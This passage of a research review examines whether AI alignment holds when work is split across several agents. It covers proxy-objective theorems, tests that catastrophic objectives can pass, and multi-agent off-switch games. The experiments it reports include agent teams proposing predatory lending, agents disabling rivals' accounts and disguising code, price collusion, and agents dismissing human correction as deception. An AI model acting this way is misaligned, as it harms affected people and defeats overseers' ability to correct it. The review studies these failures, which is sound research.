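Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only one robot, but the same arithmetic works for several. Splitting an incomplete objective into narrower ones doesn't restore the attributes it omitted, and can eliminate others. Suppose one system raises $A$ and another raises $B$. Neither objective includes $C$ or $D$, so both attributes fall to zero. If the two systems are equally strong, $A$ and $B$ end at 7.07 each, as with the single system. If the first system can take resources from the second, it can push $B$ to zero as well, which leaves both $A$ and utility at 10.

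Now suppose there are four systems, one for each attribute, so that the list is complete. The system for $A$ controls 64 of the 100 units of resources, those for $B$ and $C$ control 16 each, and the one for $D$ controls 4. Each raises its own attribute as far as it can, to the square root of its budget, and utility ends at

$$8 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 18.$$

This is better than the 14.1 that two equal systems reached, but worse than 20. A single optimizer of $4A + 2B + 2C + D$ would choose the same state. The systems' budgets act as weights in a joint objective, much as people's spending determines their weights in Negishi's theorem.

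### A complete list with the wrong weights

This weakness in a complete list matters because a designer doesn't have to leave anything out entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection from Neth's 2026 review of the earlier model. Neth found the result insightful but thought the model covered too few kinds of proxy. A designer could also use an objective that is much simpler than human values but still responds to every attribute. House prices are a rough example, since they respond to noise, schools, crime and air quality without anyone listing these things. Theorem 2 doesn't apply to such a proxy, and the objection seems right.

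Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy can be catastrophic even if it responds to every attribute. They call a proxy $\eta$-catastrophic if, as optimizing power grows without limit, the expected value to people ends up at $\eta$ or below, whatever the starting probabilities and the agent's method of optimization. If the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic proxy that increases with every attribute exists exactly when some efficient state is worth $\eta$ or less to people. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling.

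Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. In one efficient state, the agent serves as many meals as possible and customer satisfaction is zero. Some objective that gives weight to both attributes ranks this state highest.

In the news feed, the worst efficient states have one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero. By the theorem, some proxy that responds to all four attributes leads to a utility of only 10, no better than the result from a system that responds to advertising revenue alone. So the second half of the definition of value completeness, that values must be in the right proportions, matters as much as the first. But the proportions needn't be perfect, since the four systems with badly unequal budgets still reached 18.

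### Tests that a dangerous objective can pass

Developers who can't write down the right objective might train a system and then test whether its values are close enough to people's. Cross and colleagues' other theorems concern such tests. In a world with finitely many states, a system passes if its valuation differs from people's in at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic objective can pass whenever the test permits even one disagreement. If people regard some states as perfect and assign at least three different values across all states, the test can safely permit as many disagreements as there are perfect states.

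For example, suppose an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People value the setting where both trains go straight at 0.9, the two where only one train turns at 0.7 and 0.4, and the one where both turn and crash at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. It disagrees with people about only one setting in four, but it will cause a crash every time. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and disagreement about just one could still be enough to cause a crash.

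A sensible inspector would check the crashes first instead of counting every setting equally, but this helps less in a continuous world. For that case, Cross and colleagues require the two valuations to differ by at most $\alpha$ except on a small share of states, and the inspector can draw the states to test from any probability density. However strict the test is, some catastrophic objective passes it. The proof constructs one by adding a spike to people's values at the worst state. The spike makes that state rank highest, and it is so narrow that tests almost never land on it. An inspector who knew the worst state could test it directly, but the spike could then be placed next to it.

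These theorems show that such objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues say the theorems don't show how often training would produce one. They describe their spike as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural objectives that pass a strong test to be well aligned. The results are a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but only a weak reason to expect disaster.

Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard systems optimize, for example with a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction $q$ of possible actions instead of taking the best. Suppose an agent ranks a million plans and wrongly puts a disaster first. A maximizer would choose the disaster, while a quantilizer with $q$ set at 1 percent would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. This protection depends on disasters being rare among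 highly ranked plans. In the railway example, the top half of the four settings includes the crash, so a quantilizer with $q$ at 50 percent would crash the trains half the time.

The risk also depends on the number of systems. If 10,000 quantilizers each make one such choice independently, the chance that at least one chooses a disaster is $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 63 percent. People could tolerate this if each disaster were small, as it would be for a burrito machine.

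### Leaving everything else alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for the problem their theorem identifies, which are close to formal versions of task limits and human correction. For both, they keep the assumption that the set of acceptable states is compact, and also assume that $U$ is concave, $C$ is convex, and both are twice differentiable.

The first remedy requires the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The proxy is people's own utility function with those attributes fixed, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This is safe but can be useless. At $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, $C$ and $D$ take up 98 of the 100 units of resources, and the robot can't improve on the current split of the other 2 between $A$ and $B$.

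The remedy works much better if a person keeps choosing new jobs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility converges to its maximum if each job mentions only the attributes that are most and least sensitive at that moment and the system holds the rest fixed. In the feed, the first job could cover $A$ and $C$, which moves the state to $(5, 1, 5, 7)$ and utility to 18. A second job covering $B$ and $D$ moves the state to $(5, 5, 5, 5)$ and utility to 20. These two narrow jobs reached the best possible state, and neither system needed a complete list of attributes. However, the person had to know which attributes to trade, and each system had to leave unmentioned attributes alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call leaving them alone a fundamentally difficult problem.

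The remedy still works with any number of systems if each one leaves the unmentioned attributes exactly as they were. Approximate limits can fail as the pump controllers' allowances did. "Unchanged" also becomes ambiguous, because a system that holds $B$ still would undo the work of another whose job is to raise it. Each system should presumably limit only its own effects, but effects can combine. For example, a cleaning robot that uses bleach and another that uses ammonia each leave the air safe on their own but produce a poisonous gas together, so somebody has to look at both robots to prevent it.

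### Changing the objective in time

In the second remedy, the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals of length $\delta$ and either gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. This achieves nothing in the worst case. The robot might destroy an unmentioned attribute for a trivial gain in the proxy before her next check, so her safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

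Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces attributes outside its proxy only to free resources for those in it. Suppose the proxy contains the $J$ attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities, and values them as people do when all other attributes are held fixed. By Theorem 3, every efficient move that raises the proxy within some neighbourhood of the present state also raises utility. If the robot moves more slowly than $\varepsilon$ and the time between checks is $\delta$, it travels less than $\varepsilon\delta$ between checks, and utility rises as long as that distance keeps it inside the neighbourhood. The person can repeat this until the $J + 1$ most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

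In the feed, an attribute's sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$, so $A$ and $B$ are the right attributes to mention at the start, and the person should stop at $(5, 5, 5, 5)$. If $A$ and $B$ each rise by half a point a month, the feed reaches that point in eight months. If she checked only once a year, she would find the feed at $(7, 7, 1, 1)$. Utility would be back at 16, so from the total alone she would conclude that nothing had happened.

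Adding systems shortens the time available. If $N$ systems each push the world in the same direction at speed $\varepsilon$, it moves at $N\varepsilon$. To keep the guarantee in a safe neighbourhood of radius $r$, people have to check at intervals of

$$\delta < \frac{r}{N\varepsilon}.$$

Ten times as many systems need checks ten times as often. Systems that push in different directions need fewer.

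In the model, one person also sees every attribute and controls the only robot. With many systems, the remedy works only if somebody can see their combined effects and change what all of them do. That person has to know which attributes currently matter most per unit of resources and be able to revise her answer later, but she doesn't have to write down all of human values. This limited requirement is the best formal support for the counterargument that human coordination can supply missing values.

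### Agents that wait alone but not together

People can correct a robot's objective only if the robot doesn't stop them. Alignment researchers call an AI system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and other researchers studied this with the off-switch game, in which an AI agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person's approval. The agent has the same objective as the person but is uncertain about $u$, the value of the action to her. If she approves every good action and blocks every harmful one, waiting has an average value of $E[\max(u, 0)]$. This is at least as high as the value of acting, $E[u]$, or of switching off, 0, so uncertainty gives the agent a reason to wait.

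This result is fragile even for one agent. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines a related model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which an AI system learns a person's goals while helping her. Small changes can make the system incorrigible if the person makes mistakes, charges for her feedback or plays the game more than once.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether agents that would each wait when alone also wait when acting together. The only earlier work they knew of on this question was *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), which studied some simpler two-agent cases.

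In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the result is worth $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the campaigns' true values. The manager knows these values but sometimes chooses badly. If one agent is switched off, the other expects 0.49 from waiting for approval and 0.48 from launching without it, so it waits. The table shows what agents 1 and 2 expect, in that order, when both are on.

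| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Launching without approval is now each agent's best response to the other. If either agent waits, the manager might run only the other's campaign, which the waiting agent believes is bad.

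Agrawal and colleagues explain the change through each agent's marginal contribution. Under their assumption about how the manager errs, an agent waits if the absolute expected value of its action is at most half the variance. On its own, agent 1 waits because its action has an expected value of 0.48 and the limit is 0.5. If agent 2 launches anyway, agent 1's launch changes the result by $0.4(u_1 - u_2)$. The expected change is 0.38 and the limit falls to 0.16, so agent 1 is confident enough about its contribution not to wait.

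They also prove that this can't happen if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to the value of each of an agent's options, so it doesn't change which one the agent chooses. With additive values, a group of any size is corrigible exactly when each member is. Values aren't additive for campaigns that share a budget or farms that share a river.

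Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites the paper as evidence that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. The theorem establishes that corrigibility can fail to carry over, but it is less clear how often it does. Agrawal and colleagues describe failure as "the norm" for the other ways of combining values that they tried, but leave the supporting plots to a later version. One of their examples suggests that failure is less common when the combination is close to additive. If running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign stops waiting, but an agent that expects anything from −0.5 to 0.35 still waits.

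The example also needs a manager with rather poor judgment, who would approve a campaign worth 0.48 only 62 percent of the time. If she always chose the best available option, waiting could never make the result worse, because it only gives her more options. The agents also behave oddly, since each knows that the other disagrees with it about both campaigns, yet neither becomes less confident. They can't communicate and must choose at the same time. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that communication, learning or taking turns could make the problem better or worse.

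The model has one manager for both agents, so it is probably too optimistic about an economy, where systems answer to different people. An earlier draft by Agrawal and colleagues had two rival countries, each with an AI system that defends it against cyberattacks. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if neither does. If only one system waits, its country gets 2 and the other gets 4. Each system therefore does best by doing whatever the other does. These countries need only a credible assurance that the other will wait, unlike the boards in Critch's story, which wanted to cancel their meetings whatever the others did.

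Designers could also avoid relying on uncertainty by ranking deference to people strictly above task reward, as Nayebi does in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. An agent built this way shouldn't give up deference for an expected gain of 0.02, although Nayebi's proofs concern a single agent.

### Blame in a loop of people and machines

Even if every system accepts correction, people may not be able to work out who should have prevented a harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that this sometimes becomes mathematically impossible. They set four requirements for dividing responsibility for an outcome among people and AI agents:

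1. Nobody is responsible for an outcome they didn't help to cause.
2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
3. At least one participant has more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents. For example, a doctor reviews an AI system's advice, and her decisions feed back into the system that produced it. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each AI agent's autonomy from 0 to 1 by multiplying two numbers. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let $\Lambda$ be the lowest result among the AI agents in such loops. They argue that for some outcomes that only the loop can cause, no participant can foresee the outcome with a probability above $1 - \Lambda$. If the smallest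 loop has $n$ participants, their shares add up to at most $n(1 - \Lambda)$. This is less than 1, and the fourth requirement fails, whenever

$$\Lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. Tibebu and Shemtaga's imaginary hospital has a $\Lambda$ of 0.175, far below it, while their imaginary trading firm is close at 0.621. If the firm's $\Lambda$ rose to 0.7, the shares could add up to at most 0.9, leaving a tenth of the responsibility that nobody could be given. The result doesn't apply to systems without such loops, such as one where officials review the output but their responses don't feed back into the system. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran simulations on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but acknowledge that these only check the model's internal consistency.

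The step from autonomy to foresight looks doubtful. The proof sketch goes from a limit on how much information a participant has about the outcome to the conclusion that they must assign it a low probability, but someone with little information can still assign a high probability. If a trading loop causes a small loss on 95 days out of 100, a trader who knows nothing about the algorithms can still foresee tomorrow's loss with 95 percent confidence.

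The formula also implies that larger loops are easier to hold accountable, since the threshold rises from 0.5 for a loop of two to 0.9 for a loop of ten. Each new participant can take another share of the responsibility. But the four requirements don't include a minimum share for people, so a division that gives nearly all of the responsibility to the AI agents could satisfy them.

The second requirement is stricter than much existing law. Courts often hold employers liable for what their employees do, even if the employers couldn't have foreseen the particular accident. They can also hold several defendants jointly liable for one harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention joint liability themselves and note that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible as a group. People can also correct a harm without dividing the blame for it, for example by requiring permits for every pump in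 the valley.

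## Experiments with teams of AI agents

In theory, splitting an incomplete objective among several optimizers leaves it incomplete. But the agents that companies now combine into teams are language models, which learn a great deal about human values in training. Researchers have begun to test whether these agents still act on those values when each handles only a small part of a task.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with "AI organizations" on twelve tasks. An AI organization is a group of agents with different roles that communicate and work towards one goal. In each comparison, the single agent and every member of the organization ran on the same model, so the model alone couldn't explain a difference in behaviour.

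### The same job for one agent and for a team

Ten of the tasks were for a consultancy. Each began with a client's request, modelled on misconduct that had led a US federal agency to take action against a company. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 percent. It mentions that its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority communities, who often extend their loans and pay late fees. In the real case, Countrywide Financial paid \$335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of roles and had to imagine the consultancy's discussions before writing its own proposal.

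The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents that approved each other's code. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which fake stories tended to be more popular. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

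Seven language models graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics. The ethics grade measured agreement with principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, an AI company. Shen and colleagues could evaluate the programs without these judges by running them on new data and counting the fake articles and the missed cases of sepsis.

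With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than single agents at business but worse at ethics. Consultancy proposals from single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on average. Some of that gap came from refusals, which earned nearly full marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that did what the client asked.

Language models might give better scores to cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters, who didn't know which system had written each proposal, gave the organizations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72. Only one person rated each proposal, so nobody knows how well the raters would have agreed, but the gap is too large to dismiss as noise.

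In one run of the bank scenario, a single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and suggested products that would help them build a credit history. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organization of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas, steering them into refinancing every 18 months, and recruiting them through free classes on managing money. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. Some of its members had raised ethical concerns, but the only trace of these in the proposal was a plan to document a business justification in case regulators asked.

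### How a team loses a value

From the transcripts, Shen and colleagues identified two main ways organizations went wrong. First, when a manager split up a task, constraints it didn't write into a subtask tended to disappear. Second, agents with broad roles raised concerns about the bank's request, while agents assigned to financial projections or web searches just did that work.

This resembles the accumulation argument, except that the pump controllers on the river had no information about herons. But every agent in the consultancy ran on a model that could recognize predatory lending, and usually did when it handled the whole request. The experiment therefore tests whether agents lose values because their assignments are narrow, rather than because they lack knowledge.

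One agent on a software team wrote in the documentation that the news program should minimize misinformation, but another had written ranking code that put the articles with the *highest* misinformation scores first. Fake stories made up 88 percent of the recommendations, compared with 20 percent for a single agent's program. The code would have made sense in a tool for finding misinformation, so the agent may have misunderstood its job. Shen and colleagues accept that poor coordination can cause ethical failures, and it may explain some of the gap they measured.

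The second problem was that objections didn't spread. Agents that raised ethical concerns by email got no response, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them. The communication director heard mostly from the agents that were willing to help. In the news task, a coding agent approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Human organizations have these problems too, but here the objectors had no leverage, because the other agents could finish the proposal without them.

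Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organizations, with 3 to 16 agents and various hierarchies and contact lists. The arrangement made little difference to ethics scores, which depended mainly on how many agents were told to ignore ethics. In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight Opus 4.1 agents all scored below a single agent, but scores didn't fall steadily as teams grew. Most of the loss therefore came from dividing the task at all, which doesn't fit a simple picture of values weakening with each further delegation. Scores for a newer model, Opus 4.5, did decline as teams grew from one agent to eight, but eight agents are too few to establish a trend for an economy.

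### What changed with other models

Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5. If the model were merely more cautious, ethics scores would have risen by the same amount for single agents and organizations. The table shows how far organizations scored below single agents on ethics and above them on business. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics deficit, Opus 4.1 | Ethics deficit, Opus 4.5 | Business advantage, Opus 4.1 | Business advantage, Opus 4.5 |
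|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.550 | 0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.013 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.098 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethical gap between organizations and single agents almost closed. The organizations' business advantage nearly disappeared too, which suggests that much of their earlier success came from doing things a single agent wouldn't do. In the news task, single agents and organizations both improved by about 0.21 on ethics, so the gap stayed the same. Opus 4.5 organizations also still produced a few very unethical proposals for opening a car plant and for influencing an election, which the averages don't show.

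The gap was large again with Claude Sonnet 4, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group, so dividing the work could not lower its score much. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to format their emails correctly, and their organizations were worse at business than single agents. When Shen and colleagues graded OpenAI's models against the rules OpenAI publishes for them, single agents did better than organizations in only some scenarios, including the bank scenario.

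Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers later models, though it doesn't repeat these tasks. In one experiment, where the facts had nothing to do with ethics, four agents had to make choices such as picking between two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong candidate, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Dividing information among agents can therefore cause a group to lose important facts even when nobody benefits from the loss, and a better model can greatly reduce that loss.

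The Opus 4.5 result is good evidence that dividing a task among agents doesn't inevitably lose values. But the improvement came from changing the model behind every agent, including the one that only searched the web. If every agent on a team has to recognize predatory lending, giving agents narrow jobs reduces how much they need to know about human values by less than people had hoped. That would matter a great deal for Drexler's stripped-down services, but less for narrow services built from general language models, which already have that knowledge.

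The experiment offers less support for the completeness claim. The consultancy scenarios were all based on conduct that a regulator had alleged was unlawful. An organization that reliably obeyed existing laws on lending, emissions and medical marketing would have avoided many of the worst proposals, even though those laws are far from a complete account of what people care about.

### One client and one goal

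An AI consultancy also differs from an economy in ways that limit what we can infer from it. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) argues that a group of agents isn't a society unless its members have objectives they can pursue even against each other or the system. A planner, a coder and a reviewer that exist only to produce one program don't meet this condition, and the paper treats them as a single unit of action.

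This makes the consultancy a poor test of the direction claim. Its members pushed towards higher profits because the client asked them to. An experiment that starts with one shared goal can't answer the difficult question about an economy, which is whether systems with separate and partly conflicting orders would push the world in a consistent direction.

The borrowers weren't represented either. A real bank's customers can complain, sue or move to a competitor. The real penalties that Shen and colleagues drew on existed only because somebody eventually noticed the misconduct and acted. In the experiment, nobody intervened between the client's request and the finished proposal. The bank's directors might have rejected a plan to exploit poor borrowers if they had seen it. The experiment measures what a team does before people have a chance to correct it, so it provides little evidence about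 whether correction would work.

An economy could also produce worse outcomes than the consultancy. The bank's directors could read the whole plan in one document, but nobody in an economy sees everything that happens to the tomatoes, the river and the village wells. If a more predatory proposal earned more money, banks that used it might grow at the expense of those that didn't. Because the researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, the results don't measure how often a team would lose an important value in ordinary work.

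Some informal evidence on how agents respond to human correction comes from the AI Village, a project in which 27 agents now work together for eight hours a day on goals such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents usually accept correction. But they once spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it didn't exist, they decided the people were deceiving them, and they recorded the episode as a time when they had rightly trusted their shared experience.

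Kozobarich also describes how a plan for a scavenger hunt grew within five minutes to include buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a zoomable collage of the world. Each addition made sense given the one before, but the project became impossible to carry out. The Village isn't a controlled experiment, so these stories can't show how common such failures are, but they show that a person with the authority to correct a group of agents may still have to persuade them.

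### Three agents and one codebase

Giving agents conflicting orders is a better test of direction. Anthropic had three copies of a model work on the same Python program and told each to translate it into a different language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the conflict never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, although some agents had locked out their rivals first.

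The early stages count against the idea that many optimizers automatically add up to one. Each agent pushed hard towards its own goal, but together they didn't move the program in any consistent direction. They still did damage, so the group had some of an optimizer's power.

When agents reached a truce, they often cleaned up their malicious code and asked a person to settle the matter, which is the kind of correction that optimists about human coordination hope for. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they settled it themselves with a contest over whose version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up their users' orders. One agent had looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The agents had adopted a common objective, performance, that none of the three users had given them. This choice was harmless, and a sensible manager might have made it too, but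 it shows how agents can resolve a conflict by agreeing on something easy to measure.

Anthropic also found evidence that different systems make errors in the same direction, as the accumulation argument assumes. When 30 copies of a model started work on a game, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could accept only a limited number of jobs. They had no other way to coordinate, so each sent it requests over and over. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. If agents with the same habits managed the pumps on the river, their mistakes would be less likely to cancel out. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models.

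### Twenty hours of cheap computing

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that compete for a fixed resource. Agents A, B and C shared one processor, and each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of processor time cost \$30 each and later hours cost \$150. Each agent started with \$180, exactly enough for the first stage at the cheap rate, and received \$500 for completing that stage. The second stage would cost \$120 at the cheap rate but \$600 at the expensive one, which no agent could afford. An agent therefore had to complete all ten hours of its work in the cheap period, which had room for only two agents to finish.

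The agents queued in alphabetical order and went to the back after each stage. An agent that had just finished a stage could "guarantee" one other agent, which moved that agent to the front. In four of six trials, A did this after its first stage, and never chose B. In some runs, A explicitly described C as an ally, and C often guaranteed A in return. When guarantees were free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used up the cheap hours. When each guarantee cost \$80, the alliance usually ended after A had finished.

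The table compares these two patterns with what the rules imply if nobody gives a guarantee.

| Arrangement | Order of stages in the cheap period | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantees | A, B, C | None |
| Free guarantees | A, C, A, C | A's and C's |
| Guarantees cost \$80 | A, C, A | A's |

Huang and colleagues treat the alliance as a harmful monopoly, and it did harm B. But it also finished two jobs, the most possible, whereas an ordinary queue would have finished none. The fee weakened the monopoly but left a job unfinished. Whether the alliance failed depends on how much weight B gets. The agents' pursuit of their own profit gave B no weight, and Pareto efficiency has the same problem.

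On the direction claim, the experiment shows that self-interested agents can form a coalition that nobody designed. However, six trials with three agents are very few, and changing one fee changed the result. The experiment doesn't support the power claim, because the agents never had more than one processor between them. A fairer outcome would not have required complete values either, since whoever ran the processor could have drawn lots for the cheap hours or charged less for the later ones.

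Huang and colleagues also set up a market in which three agents sold identical goods that cost them \$10. They counted a run as collusion if prices rose over ten rounds or stayed high. The agents colluded in one run out of five with basic instructions, in none when they were told to value long-term returns, and in three when they also had a patient, profit-seeking persona. With so few runs, these differences could easily be chance. Anthropic's sellers colluded more readily, beginning to coordinate almost immediately when they had a private channel and matching prices to the penny through public listings when they didn't.

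Agents can also fail to cooperate when cooperation would help everyone. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents could complete a project only if each took a different step, but two of the steps paid poorly for the time they required. In all three runs, the agents waited for someone else to take the poorly paid steps, and the project failed. Pursuing profit held a group together in the other setting but kept the agents from acting in this one, so the rules of the setting seem to matter more than any general tendency to merge.

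### An auction among specialists

The strongest experimental case for joint direction comes from an artificial market. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds on Hayek's idea that prices can coordinate people who each know only a little. The agents in this market are sets of instructions for one language model, and most can do only part of a task. For a mathematics problem, some plan, some calculate and some check, and each can write only a short passage at a time.

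At each step, the agents that consider themselves suited to the situation enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and keeps any reward the action earns. If agent $t$ bids $b_t$ and earns reward $r_t$, its wealth and that of the previous agent change as follows:

$$W_t \leftarrow W_t - b_t + r_t, \qquad W_{t-1} \leftarrow W_{t-1} + b_t.$$

Suppose a planner bids 2, a calculator then bids 3, and a checker bids 5 and earns a reward of 10 for the right answer. The planner pays 2 to the auctioneer and receives 3 from the calculator, so it gains 1. The calculator gains 2 and the checker gains 5. Agents can therefore profit from useful early work even though only the last step earns a reward. Agents that run out of money disappear, and the system creates variants of the richest ones.

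This improved the groups' results considerably. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 15.9 percent to 57.0 percent in the best run, compared with 51.9 percent for a single agent without the restrictions. But the average across runs was only 43.9 percent, so the market didn't reliably beat the single agent. Qi and colleagues report gains on four other tasks, including financial research and computer hardware design. On the financial questions, a group whose members could each use only one tool improved from 45 to 60 percent, while a single agent with all the tools got 45 percent.

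These results support the power claim, because limited agents together solved problems that their restrictions kept them from solving alone. They also support the direction claim, because the auctions and bankruptcies select for sequences of actions that earn the reward. No agent needs to represent the group's goal, just as none of Bostrom's flour beetles did.

The researchers choose the reward, however, and the reward sets the direction. Payments between agents cancel out, so apart from rent and starting funds, the group gains only what the task pays, less the first bid of each attempt. The main results measure performance and don't test whether the reward leaves out something people value. If it did, an agent that protected that thing at the expense of the reward would leave the group with less money, and selection would presumably tend to remove such behaviour. This would reproduce the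 competitive step of the accumulation argument in a laboratory. But the researchers could also change the reward and let the group adapt, which people can't always do with a real market.

Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 pieces of software. They found 266, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. But the group used about four times as much computation and was free to search anywhere. In the code assigned to the separate agents, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per unit of computation. So the total grew with the number of agents and their freedom to search, and there is little sign that cooperation made each agent more powerful.

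### Does alignment compose?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, draws the general conclusion from experiments such as Shen and colleagues' that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned agents isn't necessarily aligned itself. He argues that if the group needs a separate test, the guarantee for its members didn't carry over. The same problem arises again when groups interact with institutions and with each other.

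The claim that alignment doesn't *always* compose needs only one counterexample, but whether a case qualifies depends on what counts as an aligned agent. The Opus 4.1 consultancy is a good counterexample if an aligned agent is one that behaves well on a whole task by itself. But if an aligned agent must also behave well when it has a narrow role and careless colleagues, the members of the consultancy weren't aligned to begin with. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

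His other examples have similar limits. In one study, an agent counts as aligned if it follows its own default opinion, and pressure to conform can move a population to the opposite opinion. This shows a group can behave differently from its members, but the new opinion might be better than the default. In another study, changing the order in which agents interact changes the group's decision. This is a reason to test groups separately from their members, but it doesn't show that groups usually make bad decisions.

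With Opus 4.5, organizations were almost as ethical as single agents in eleven of the twelve tasks taken together, which counts against any stronger claim that alignment *never* composes. Agrawal and colleagues' theorem on corrigible groups with additive values also counts against that claim. Shen and colleagues' wording, that alignment doesn't compose "by default", fits this evidence better than Großmann's.

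Großmann's claim is most convincing for agents that serve different people. Two farms can empty their shared aquifer even if each pump controller obeys its farmer perfectly. The three agents in Anthropic's experiment couldn't all obey their orders, because one program couldn't be written in three languages at once. In such cases, someone has to decide between the users or give them a rule for deciding.

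He infers that alignment has to be established separately at every level, from the single agent to society. But this may be easier at some levels than at others. A quota on the aquifer requires only a limit and someone to enforce it, with no change to the farmers' controllers. A consultancy whose agents ignore objections may need a different model, or a rule that the communication director must read every objection before writing the proposal. Shen and colleagues suggest studying monitor agents and constraints on whole organizations. Such research could show how much of the lost behaviour these simple rules restore.

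## What human economies show about filling the gaps

Experiments with teams of AI agents last a few hours, but people have divided work into narrow jobs for centuries. Human economies are therefore the only long record of what such jobs, taken together, leave out and how long people take to fix it. Four episodes are documented well enough to compare: leaded petrol, sulphur dioxide from American power stations, the mortgage boom before 2008, and a stock market crash in 2010 that lasted about half an hour. The record probably makes economies look better than they are, because it omits harms that nobody has noticed.

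### Lead in petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1922 to stop engines from knocking. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes the first warning, which came that same decade, when workers who handled the additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, fell ill. Four-fifths of them had convulsions and five died. Production paused briefly, then resumed.

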